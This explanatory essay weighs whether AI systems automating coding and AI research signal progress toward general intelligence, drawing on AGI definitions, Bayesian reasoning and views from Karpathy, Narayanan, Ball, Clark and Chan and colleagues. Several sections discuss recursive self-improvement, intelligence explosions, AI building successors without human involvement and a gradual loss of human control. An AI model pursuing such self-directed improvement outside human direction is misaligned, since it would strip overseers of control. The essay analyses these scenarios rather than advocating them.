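# Whether automating routine cognitive work and AI engineering indicates progress toward general intelligence

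## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do or learn the full range of human cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and they now give a growing share of that work to AI systems, which write code, run experiments and help analyse the results. Some people take this as a sign that AGI is near. Others reply that compilers (programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions), operating systems and the internet also took over mental work and helped engineers build their successors, and that none of them was intelligent.

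*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures showing that AI systems generate half of the new code at Google. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

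"AI research automation" can mean anything from a company using AI to suggest hypotheses to one running teams of artificial researchers through the whole research process. Chan and colleagues divide that process into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing and debugging code), running the experiments, and analysing the results. They also treat the extent of automation and its effects as separate questions, both still uncertain.

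### The argument from ability and the argument from acceleration

Two different arguments lead from this observation to AGI, and people often run them together.

The *argument from ability* holds that AI systems already have much of what general intelligence requires, because they now do much of the engineering at AI companies. This work takes planning, debugging and reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and people who can do it can usually do a great many other things. It is doubtful that the same holds for machines, because a machine can have one skill without the others that accompany it in people. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could do nothing except play chess.

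The *argument from acceleration* is that automating AI research will speed up the work that leads to AGI, regardless of how general today's systems are. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives a plain version of this argument, saying the company expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years.

AI systems can speed up research without having general ability, and METR's findings at Anthropic seem to be an example. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its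 own.

Conversely, a system with the full range of human abilities might speed up research very little if experiments had to wait for computing power, which Chan and colleagues list among the bottlenecks that could dampen any acceleration. It might also lack skill at AI research, as most people do. For similar reasons, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists AGI separately from "Recursive AI", its term for a system that can carry out the entire AI research cycle without human input. The paper says that some strategically relevant types of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

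The two arguments therefore need different evidence. The argument from ability depends on how broad the systems' skills are and whether skill at engineering carries over to other work. The argument from acceleration depends on the pace of research, but measuring a speed-up doesn't show how far away AGI was at the old pace. METR's overall range for the speed-up at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. If AGI was 30 years away at the old pace, a lasting speed-up in that range would bring it to between 10 and 23 years away. If it was 6 years away, the same speed-up would bring it to between 2 and 5. These estimates assume that the speed-up extends to whatever research AGI turns out to need, and METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the gain.

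### Three definitions of AGI

How much progress the automation of AI engineering represents depends heavily on what one is measuring progress towards.

The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Software engineering is well-paid work that many people do, so a machine that took it over would meet a noticeable part of this definition, regardless of its skill at poetry or friendship. Because the definition requires autonomy, an assistant that only makes engineers faster doesn't meet it, however much money it earns. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new set of company principles that put less emphasis on AGI than the charter did.

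Critics object that economic value is the wrong measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the iPhone, a narrow technology worth billions of dollars. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) add that some capacities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that legal or social barriers might keep a system from ever doing valuable work it is able to do.

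Morris and colleagues, who wrote from Google DeepMind, replace the single finishing line with a grid. One axis is performance, and the other is generality, which has only two values, narrow and general. The performance levels are:

- Level 0, no AI
- Level 1, "Emerging": equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better
- Level 2, "Competent": at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Level 3, "Expert": at least the 90th percentile
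- Level 4, "Exceptional": at least the 99th percentile
- Level 5, "Superhuman": better than every human

To count as a Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, an ability that the AI researcher François Chollet considers central to intelligence. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to the much higher Exceptional level. They place compilers at Level 0, in the same category as calculators.

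Automated engineering counts for less on this grid than on the economic definition. In 2023 Morris and colleagues already judged the leading language models Competent at simple coding, but rated them Emerging overall because they performed at the lower level on most other tasks. Better coding moves a system up the narrow column. Its general rating changes only if most other skills improve too, and Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks "most" means. The grid is harsh partly because it has only two columns, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. A system that spread from coding to designing experiments and then analysing them might register on such a scale while remaining "narrow" on the original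 one.

Hendrycks and colleagues take a psychometric approach, borrowing from the tests psychologists use to measure human abilities. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and give each 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

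Programming is not one of the ten abilities, so it would affect the score only through those it draws on. GPT-5 already had full marks in two of the most obvious, mathematics, and reading and writing. It had 7 points out of 10 in on-the-spot reasoning and 4 in working memory, so it could still gain some points there. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. A model could go from writing a tenth of a company's code to writing all of it and gain only a few points.

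Hendrycks and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that success at coding shows breadth. Engineers can work around a model's lack of long-term memory by loading an entire codebase into its context window, the text it can take in at once. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and predict that this one will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That prediction can be tested. If a system reliably carried out engineering projects of that length, either it would have acquired something like the missing memory or the workaround would handle longer tasks than they predicted.

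The single score has its own problems. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets strength in one domain make up for a zero in another (a geometric mean of the same ten scores would be zero for both models). Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI as tests for settling claims, notes a gap that bears more directly on the argument from ability. The fixed list of ten domains stops a system from passing on a favourable subset, but the test does not require skills to transfer to novel conditions.

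Differences in definition have large effects on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. According to the study, definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training who look at the same data and agree on the terms often still reach very different conclusions.

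### Routine work and well-specified work

The word "routine" is also ambiguous. In everyday speech, a routine task is something a competent person does often and without much thought. Chan and colleagues use the word roughly this way when they call writing code and running experiments routine tasks. Economists use a stricter definition. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task routine if it "can be accomplished by machines following explicit programmed rules". Their earliest example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to instructions on punched cards.

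This definition does not depend on how difficult a task is for people. Long division is routine. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are nonroutine, although most adults can do both, because in 2003 nobody could write down the rules. The paper quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell."

A coding task can be *well specified* without being routine. A task is well specified if someone can state its goal in advance and check the result. Suppose a shop's payment page crashes whenever a customer's name contains an accent. The goal is clear, and a short test will show whether a repair works, but no list of rules leads from the crash to its cause. By contrast, compiling the repaired program is routine in the strict sense, because a compiler applies explicit rules throughout.

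This helps the argument from ability up to a point. Autor and colleagues wrote that tasks demanding flexibility, creativity and generalised problem-solving did "not (yet)" lend themselves to computerisation, and an AI system that finds and repairs unfamiliar faults is now doing a task of that kind. But they also warned against assuming that a computer must reproduce everything a person does to take over a task. Cash machines, for example, took over much of bank tellers' work without verifying signatures or making conversation. They also borrowed the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility, so a manual task that seems to need adaptive sight and movement can often be automated in a well-controlled setting. A code repository with thorough tests, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences, is arguably such a setting.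 Choosing which research question is worth a year of a team's time is neither routine nor well specified, so success at repairing faults is weaker evidence of the ability to make that choice.

### General-purpose technologies

People who compare AI with earlier inventions often call it a *general-purpose technology*. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for this in 1995, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate in a comparison of electricity with information technology. The technology should spread to most sectors of the economy. It should keep improving, and so keep lowering costs for its users. And it should make it easier to invent new products and processes.

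"General" describes how many uses people find for something in the phrase "general-purpose technology", but how many kinds of cognitive work one system can do or learn in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Electricity meets all three criteria for a general-purpose technology but has no cognitive abilities. Computers meet them too, and engineers have long used computers to design better ones. If an AI system spread everywhere, improved every year and helped produce its own successor, that would fit AGI and a familiar kind of technology equally well, so the criteria can't be used to tell them apart.

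### What "indicates" means

An observation indicates something to the extent that it is more probable if that thing is true than if it is false. Statisticians express this as a *likelihood ratio*. Here it is the probability of seeing the automation if AGI is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI is not near, with "near" standing for some fixed period and some fixed definition. To update a belief, one multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

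odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. Out of 1,000 imagined worlds like ours, it would be near in 200 and not near in 800. Suppose also that AI systems would take over most coding in 90% of the worlds where AGI is near and in 60% of the others, because one would expect machines to take over well-specified work first in either case. The ratio of these two probabilities is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Most coding would then be automated in 180 of the worlds where AGI is near and 480 of the others. After seeing coding automated, the person should raise their estimate that AGI is near from 20% to 180/660, or about 27%.

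It would be stronger evidence if a system trained mainly on engineering learned an unrelated profession from a few weeks of ordinary instruction. If the probability of this were 0.6 with AGI near and 0.1 otherwise, the ratio would be 6. Out of 1,000 cases, with AGI near in 200, it would happen in 120 of those 200 and in 80 of the other 800, so the probability that AGI is near would rise from 20% to 60%. This observation is less probable than automated coding even if AGI is near, but it is much stronger evidence because it would be so surprising if AGI were not near. Automation is weak evidence for any view when it is expected under all of them.

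This evidence is weak, but it still supports the view that AGI will come soon, which passed a test it could have failed badly. With the same invented numbers, if AI systems had failed to take over coding, the counts would have been 20 and 320, and the 20% would have fallen to about 6%.

The share of code that AI writes, the share of research that it leads and the pace of development at one company are closely connected, so multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for each would count much of the same evidence more than once. The ratio also combines the two arguments. Automation might be more common in worlds where AGI is near either because it reveals general ability or because it speeds up research and so brings AGI nearer.

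In practice, people disagree mostly about how probable this much automation would be if AGI were still far off. Sarma and colleagues propose that if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research, the assumptions behind longer timelines will need revision. This implies that they consider that much automation improbable if AGI is far off. Someone who expects the automated half to consist of well-specified engineering can consider it much more probable and revise very little. But it is easy to call a development predictable once it has happened. In 2003, economists' standard account of computerisation left novel problem-solving to people, and anyone who now says that ordinary automation was always going to reach this far has to explain why.

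## The view that this is ordinary automation continuing

One explanation is that machines have been taking over parts of programmers' work since the 1950s, and coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) are the latest stage. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla Autopilot's computer vision team, set out this view in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

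### Karpathy's continuum

Karpathy said he has a hard time telling where AI begins, because he sees it as "fundamentally an extension of computing". He described a continuum from code editors and automatic error checks, through search engines and autocomplete, to coding agents. Each made programmers faster, and programmers used them to build the next tools. In this sense, he thinks software has been recursively self-improving for decades. He used compilers as an example of how the human role changes. Once compilers could turn C programs into assembly code, people stopped writing most assembly code and worked at a more abstract level.

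He calls this gradual handover an "autonomy slider". In a call centre, for instance, he expects AI systems to handle about 80% of calls at first and pass the rest to people, who would also supervise the systems.

Patel asked whether a million copies of a true AGI, all able to do Karpathy's job, would cause an intelligence explosion. Karpathy said he expected one, "but it's business as usual", because he thinks we have been in one for decades. He put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the same category as Google Search because both help engineers build the next model. He expects AI to blend into the existing trend of economic growth, as he thinks computers and mobile phones did. When Patel objected that AGI would be labour itself and not just a tool for labourers, Karpathy replied that computers had already replaced much human labour.

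People who expect "business as usual" can still expect large changes. Karpathy said that a world with superintelligence would be "extremely foreign", and that the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of human understanding and control.

Karpathy expected gradual change because, in his experience, AI progress comes from better data, hardware, software and algorithms together, with none dominating ("everything plus 20%"). If that's right, automating one part of the work should have a limited effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disputes this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, arguing that developers can make up for a weak component by putting more resources into the others, and that AI was already speeding up AI research.

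Karpathy also relied on his recent experience writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small version of ChatGPT. Coding agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for coordinating eight graphics processors, and the agents kept generating code to replace it with the standard one. He concluded that they were not very good at writing code that nobody had written before, which building new models requires, and gave this as a reason for his longer timelines.

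Five months later he had an agent doing some of that research. In *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, Kahn (2026) describes how Karpathy set a coding agent to improve the training of a small language model and left it running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. He wrote that every leading AI company would do this, and called it "the final boss battle". The agent only had to work on 630 lines of code, far less than a leading company uses to train its models, but he thought scaling the method up was "just engineering". In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he was to help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining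 research.

All of this fits the autonomy slider, which moved faster than Karpathy's experience with nanochat had suggested it would. His reply to critics of the experiment is harder to reconcile with the continuum. They said he had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of older methods for automatically tuning AI models. He had made the same kind of argument to Patel, that the new thing is a continuation of the old one. But he replied that one of those older methods, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet.

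He may well be right, but two points on the continuum can be very far apart, so placing the next tool on it does little to predict how much that tool will be able to do. Zvi makes a related point about Karpathy's account of computing as one long process of self-improvement: "It's not obvious what that reframing pushes one towards."

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the view at much greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI "normal" doesn't imply that it is unimportant. They use the word to reject treating AI as something like a separate species. They describe current AI as normal technology, predict that it will remain so for the foreseeable future, and recommend that people treat it as a tool they can keep under control.

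Proponents of this view describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do something new. The earliest machines needed new hardware for each kind of calculation, whereas a programmable computer needed only new instructions. With machine learning, people could supply examples instead of working out the instructions themselves. A modern chatbot often needs just a request in ordinary language. In this view, a system that writes code when asked is several rungs above the first programmable computers on the same ladder.

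Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects of AI to take decades. They distinguish *invention* (new AI methods), *innovation* (products that use them), *adoption* (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and *diffusion* (the spread of that use through society). Rapid invention doesn't guarantee rapid diffusion. They looked at about 50 cases in which software was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as their risk of committing a crime. Most of the software used decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

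One of their examples shows why caution is often sensible. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was no use for early warning.

This is good evidence about hospitals and courts but much weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new coding model internally before they sell it to anyone. They don't have to persuade a hospital board, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. Narayanan acknowledges part of this. In the version of a 2026 talk that he published in his newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he observes that software engineers and AI researchers are the first to face the question of how to adapt to AI, and that capabilities in their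 fields are advancing very rapidly. AI could therefore spread quickly inside the companies that build it even if it spreads slowly through the wider economy.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the keynote behind that newsletter piece, Narayanan (2026) calls the framework "correct and useful unless/until there's a discontinuity". Because it depends on that condition, the framework can't by itself show that no discontinuity is coming. The most commonly proposed cause of one is the automation of AI research.

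### From delegation to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Narayanan distinguished six things that people often treat as the same: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. An AI company that wants to train its models more cheaply can serve as an example of how they differ.

In *task delegation*, a researcher asks an agent to speed up one piece of code, then checks the result and fixes any mistakes. Karpathy did this when he had a model rewrite part of nanochat in Rust, a language he was new to. He already had tests to catch errors and a Python version he fully understood.

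*Task automation* means that nobody has to check the work any more. This takes much higher reliability, which can be slow to achieve. Karpathy calls the process a "march of nines", in which each extra nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. He had a flawless ride in a self-driving car in about 2014, but in his five years at Tesla his team got through only two or three nines. Similarly, if an agent's code is right nine times out of ten, someone still has to check all of it to find the errors.

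*Process automation* would mean that the whole research cycle runs without people. Reliable agents for each task might not be enough for this. For example, someone has to notice that a cheaper training method has made the model worse at something the tests don't cover, and then decide whether it matters. In a 2025 comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his weblog, Narayanan gives radiology as an example. He knew of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet the number of people working in radiology was growing. He suggests that economists may be missing something when they treat a job as a bundle of tasks. He may be right, but regulation and legal liability could also explain why hospitals keep radiologists, and both matter much less inside an AI company.

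Even full process automation doesn't guarantee *faster progress*. A training run that takes three weeks on the available chips will take three weeks no matter who or what starts it, so the company may save on salaries without getting results any sooner. Progress can also speed up without process automation, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest. A company therefore doesn't have to reach the six in order.

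*Recursive self-improvement* requires the system that does the research to benefit from the gains. Karpathy's agent improved the training of a different and much smaller model, while the agent stayed the same. For the process to be recursive, those improvements would have to help produce a new agent that was better at research. Usage varies widely. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, says that when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, he meant an AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Others now use the phrase for any use of AI in AI research.

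An *intelligence explosion* requires each round of improvement to produce a next round that is at least as large or comes sooner. If the first round makes an AI system 10 points better at research and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. They never total more than 20 points, even though the system keeps improving itself. If each round instead adds 20% more than the last, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until something else limits them. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that AI models will become central to their own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

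Narayanan's distinctions are a good defence against hasty inferences. If a company announces that agents write most of its code, this shows a lot of delegation and perhaps some task automation. But the distinctions don't show that the remaining gaps are hard to close. Someone who thinks agents will soon be reliable and computing power will remain plentiful can accept all six distinctions and still expect an intelligence explosion.

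### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball makes one distinction, whereas Narayanan makes several. Ball works at OpenAI, which is trying to automate AI research, though he says he writes only for himself. *Iron Makes Iron*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026, defines *weak recursion* as the use of a technology as a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, and railways carried the materials for laying more track. Ball considers this the historical norm and points out that AI has helped build AI for years.

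In *strong recursion*, a technology would plan and build its own replacement without people directing the work. Ball knows of no historical case of this. He doesn't think humans are an exception, because parents don't design better brains for their children, even though each generation inherits more knowledge than the last.

Ball applied the distinction to METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, which concerned progress on well-specified tasks. He suspected that the tasks were very often specified by human researchers pursuing goals set by human managers. He therefore saw ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. It is useful to ask who specified the task in any report of automated research. In Karpathy's experiment, for instance, the agent devised its own changes to the code, but Karpathy chose the model, the goal and the limits within which the agent worked.

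History supports Ball's claim that people shouldn't infer strong recursion from AI's role in building AI. Nearly every important technology has helped to build its successors, so the likelihood ratio described in the previous section is close to 1. History is much less informative about whether strong recursion will happen. Iron and railways showed no sign of being able to plan, so their failure to design their successors is little evidence about whether a system that already writes and tests code will eventually design its own.

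Karpathy's continuum also raises a problem for Ball's distinction. Ball's argument depends on a dividing line, and Karpathy finds it hard to draw one anywhere between the first code editors and a fully autonomous system. Suppose people at an AI company specify every task now, only the projects next year, and only the annual goals the year after that. Each change would be modest, and it would be hard to name the day on which weak recursion became strong. If the continuum really is smooth, a company could move from the historical norm to something unprecedented through steps that each looked ordinary.

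Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI capabilities rise faster over the coming year or so than they ever have, so he doesn't use "weak" to mean slow. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026), he predicted that the effective workforces of the leading AI companies would grow within a year or two from thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, almost all of them AI systems.

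### Three claims that need separating

The view that this is ordinary automation contains three claims:

- AI is the same kind of thing as earlier tools.
- Its effects will be gradual.
- Automating AI engineering is not a step toward AGI.

People who find the first two convincing often take the third to follow from them, but it doesn't.

A system can be the same kind of thing as earlier tools and still be AGI, especially if that kind is defined broadly. Patel suggested that superintelligence would differ from automation because it could do things that humans can't. Karpathy replied that people invent new things, and he would count inventing as one more activity to automate. By that definition, a machine that could do everything a human researcher does would still be automation, so calling today's systems automation is not evidence that AGI is far away.

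Gradual improvement can still add up to a large change. Chess programs improved over several decades before Deep Blue beat the world champion. AI systems could similarly take over cognitive work a little at a time and end up able to do all of it, without a dramatic change in any single year.

Karpathy is the clearest example of someone who accepts some of these claims without the others, since he agrees with the first two and still expects AGI. He defines AGI much as OpenAI's charter does, as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. He is willing to leave out physical work, although he calls that a major concession. In October 2025 he described the problems that kept agents from working like an employee or an intern as difficult but tractable, and thought they would take about a decade to fix. The interview's title presents this as his forecast for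 AGI. For him, then, coding agents are both a continuation of ordinary automation and part of the way to AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical about AGI, but they don't quite make the third claim either. In an essay that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises, they argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that the meaningful effects of AI will depend on long-term diffusion. They object to organising expectations around a particular milestone, but this is compatible with AI becoming steadily more general, as their ladder describes. Ball's distinction concerns who controls AI development and leaves open how general the resulting systems will be.

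The third claim depends on a further premise about what today's systems lack and whether more automation of the same kind could supply it. Karpathy's own 2025 list of what was missing included continual learning, the ability to remember what one has been told and build on it. If continual learning requires an idea that nobody has had yet, agents could take over all of the well-specified engineering at AI companies and AGI could still be far away. But automating experiments is a direct step toward continual learning if it can be developed through thousands of small ones. The history of compilers and search engines can't show which is true, because nobody had those tools run experiments on their own to find a missing ingredient of general intelligence.

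## The view that automating AI research leads to general intelligence

People who see the automation of AI research as a path to general intelligence often trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that people would never need to invent anything else. Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of his own analysis of the idea, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and notes that many people have since questioned it.

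Good had described a route to such a machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first match the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then match a human baby's at many times the cost, and the baby Newton's for slightly more. They would educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also said machines might reach a limit that left them extremely useful for jobs like finding information but mostly uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it more likely than not that no such limit existed.

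Good's argument starts with general intelligence. A machine that is better than people at everything must also be better at AI research. People who make the argument today usually start with systems that are good at AI research but may be poor at much else, and they expect that research to produce general intelligence. Good's definition doesn't guarantee that it will, so the modern argument needs more premises than his.

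### The argument in five premises

1. *AI research consists of cognitive tasks that people can do at a computer.* This is largely a description of the job, although someone also has to build chips and data centres. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set that work aside and consider only software, meaning better data, algorithms and code for the chips a company already has. Narayanan might object to the word "consists", since he doubts that economists should treat a job as a bundle of tasks.

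2. *AI systems do a growing share of these tasks, and longer ones.* This is an empirical claim with a lot of evidence behind it. People mostly disagree about what it means. Dean Ball, for example, accepts it but suspects that human researchers still specify most of the tasks.

3. *Nobody knows of a remaining part that AI systems could never do.* This is partly a claim about human ignorance. It would be true if everything left were easy to automate, but also if one part were impossible and nobody had discovered that yet. Some of the academics whom Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed think they can already name an obstacle, which is coming up with ideas that change the direction of the field.

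4. *Automating the tasks speeds up AI progress.* This is also empirical, and METR's estimate for Anthropic supports it. Critics such as Ramez Naam accept that there is some feedback and deny that it is strong enough to sustain itself.

5. *Faster progress reaches AGI.* Nobody can test this directly until it happens, because it depends on what AGI turns out to require. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AGI is a clear threshold at all. Others could accept everything else on the list and still think that AGI needs a kind of research that the automated part of the field isn't doing.

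A modest version of the argument does not need the third premise. If AI systems speed up half of the research and never learn to do the other half, AGI still arrives sooner than it would have. An intelligence explosion requires much more automation, because any work that only people can do would increasingly limit the pace of research.

### Why engineering might be enough

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research* gives one of the most detailed recent defences of the argument. Clark thinks there is a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. He expects someone to demonstrate this with a smaller model within a year or two. It may be harder with the most advanced models, because they cost far more and require many people working extremely hard.

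Clark relies on the overall trend across many benchmarks, since each has flaws. One tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results from the researchers' code. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Another measures how well AI systems can further train small language models to improve their results on a set of tests. The best systems scored 25% to 28% in spring 2026, while the versions made by human experts scored 51%. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program run 52 times faster. Anthropic expects a human researcher to need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster.

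Clark concludes from this evidence that AI can now automate much, and perhaps all, of AI *engineering*. He is less sure about *research*, because he thinks AI can't yet invent radically new ideas. Good had earlier made a similar distinction, writing that machines were better at fast, accurate routine calculation and people had more imagination. Clark found only faint signs that this is changing. In one project, mathematicians directed a Google model at about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one mildly interesting to other mathematicians. Clark also notes that nothing has clearly surpassed "Move 37", a famously original move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played in the board game Go ten years earlier, and he counts this as weak evidence against machine creativity.

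His central claim is that AI systems may not need this creativity to automate their own development. He describes most AI progress as a loop in which people take a working system, make it bigger or give it more data, find out what breaks, fix it and repeat. New ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally. The rest is what he calls "schlep", the tedious work of improving and debugging, and AI systems have become very good at it. He therefore thinks it very likely that even fairly uncreative systems can improve themselves, though more slowly than creative ones would.

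This argument from acceleration assumes very little general ability, so it is hard to refute by pointing out what today's models can't do. But the field may depend heavily on new ideas even if they are rare. Without the transformer, engineers would have been scaling up something else, perhaps with much worse results.

How much faster engineering would shorten the path to AGI depends on how much of the remaining work is engineering. Suppose AGI is 12 years away, with nine years of engineering and three years of searching for one missing idea, done one after the other. Making the engineering ten times faster cuts the total to just under four years. If the engineering would take three years and the search nine, the same speed-up leaves more than nine years to go. The example is probably too pessimistic because it assumes that faster engineering doesn't speed up the search. A researcher who can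 test an idea in an afternoon instead of a month will test many more of them. As with continual learning, how much this helps depends on whether many small experiments would turn up the missing idea, which Clark's benchmarks don't measure.

### A workforce that improves itself

Chan, Winter and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, as well as Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems work as additional researchers and produce better systems, which increase the number and quality of these researchers. The loop is fast in software because a company can put an improved model to work almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

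They estimate the size of the workforce from the amount of text that AI systems can produce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. They treat this as one researcher's working day, so dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the range at 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ.

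This calculation of how many AI researchers a company could run assumes that AI systems will become as good as human experts and cost about the same to run as today's systems. It also allocates all of the computing power to the researchers and none to their experiments. A company would have to divide its chips between the two, and 20 million researchers waiting to run experiments might achieve little more than a much smaller number.

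To show that the number of researchers matters, the authors argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. I think most people in the field would agree, but it doesn't follow that ten times as many researchers would speed up progress by a similar amount. A restaurant with ten cooks could barely open if it lost nine of them, but hiring 90 more wouldn't let it serve ten times as many meals, because it wouldn't have enough stoves.

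Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that earlier technologies also had feedback loops, since better computer chips run better chip-design software. They think AI differs in how much of the work the technology does. Faster chips speed up only the part of chip design that software handles, and engineers still take as long as before to make their decisions. As AI systems take over more of AI research, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next one. Compilers never took over a growing share of the work of writing compilers, but whether AI systems will keep taking over more of AI research is disputed.

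Chan, Winter and colleagues list four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. They consider the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They say that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would constrain progress. This lack of data is the main reason the third premise can't be rejected.

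They expect companies to automate AI research before most other work because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies know best. These advantages make automation more likely, but most other work lacks them, so automating AI research is weaker evidence of general ability. In biology, for instance, they think progress might have to rely on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. They acknowledge that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they do so generally. Automating AI research could therefore produce very fast progress but still reach AGI late.

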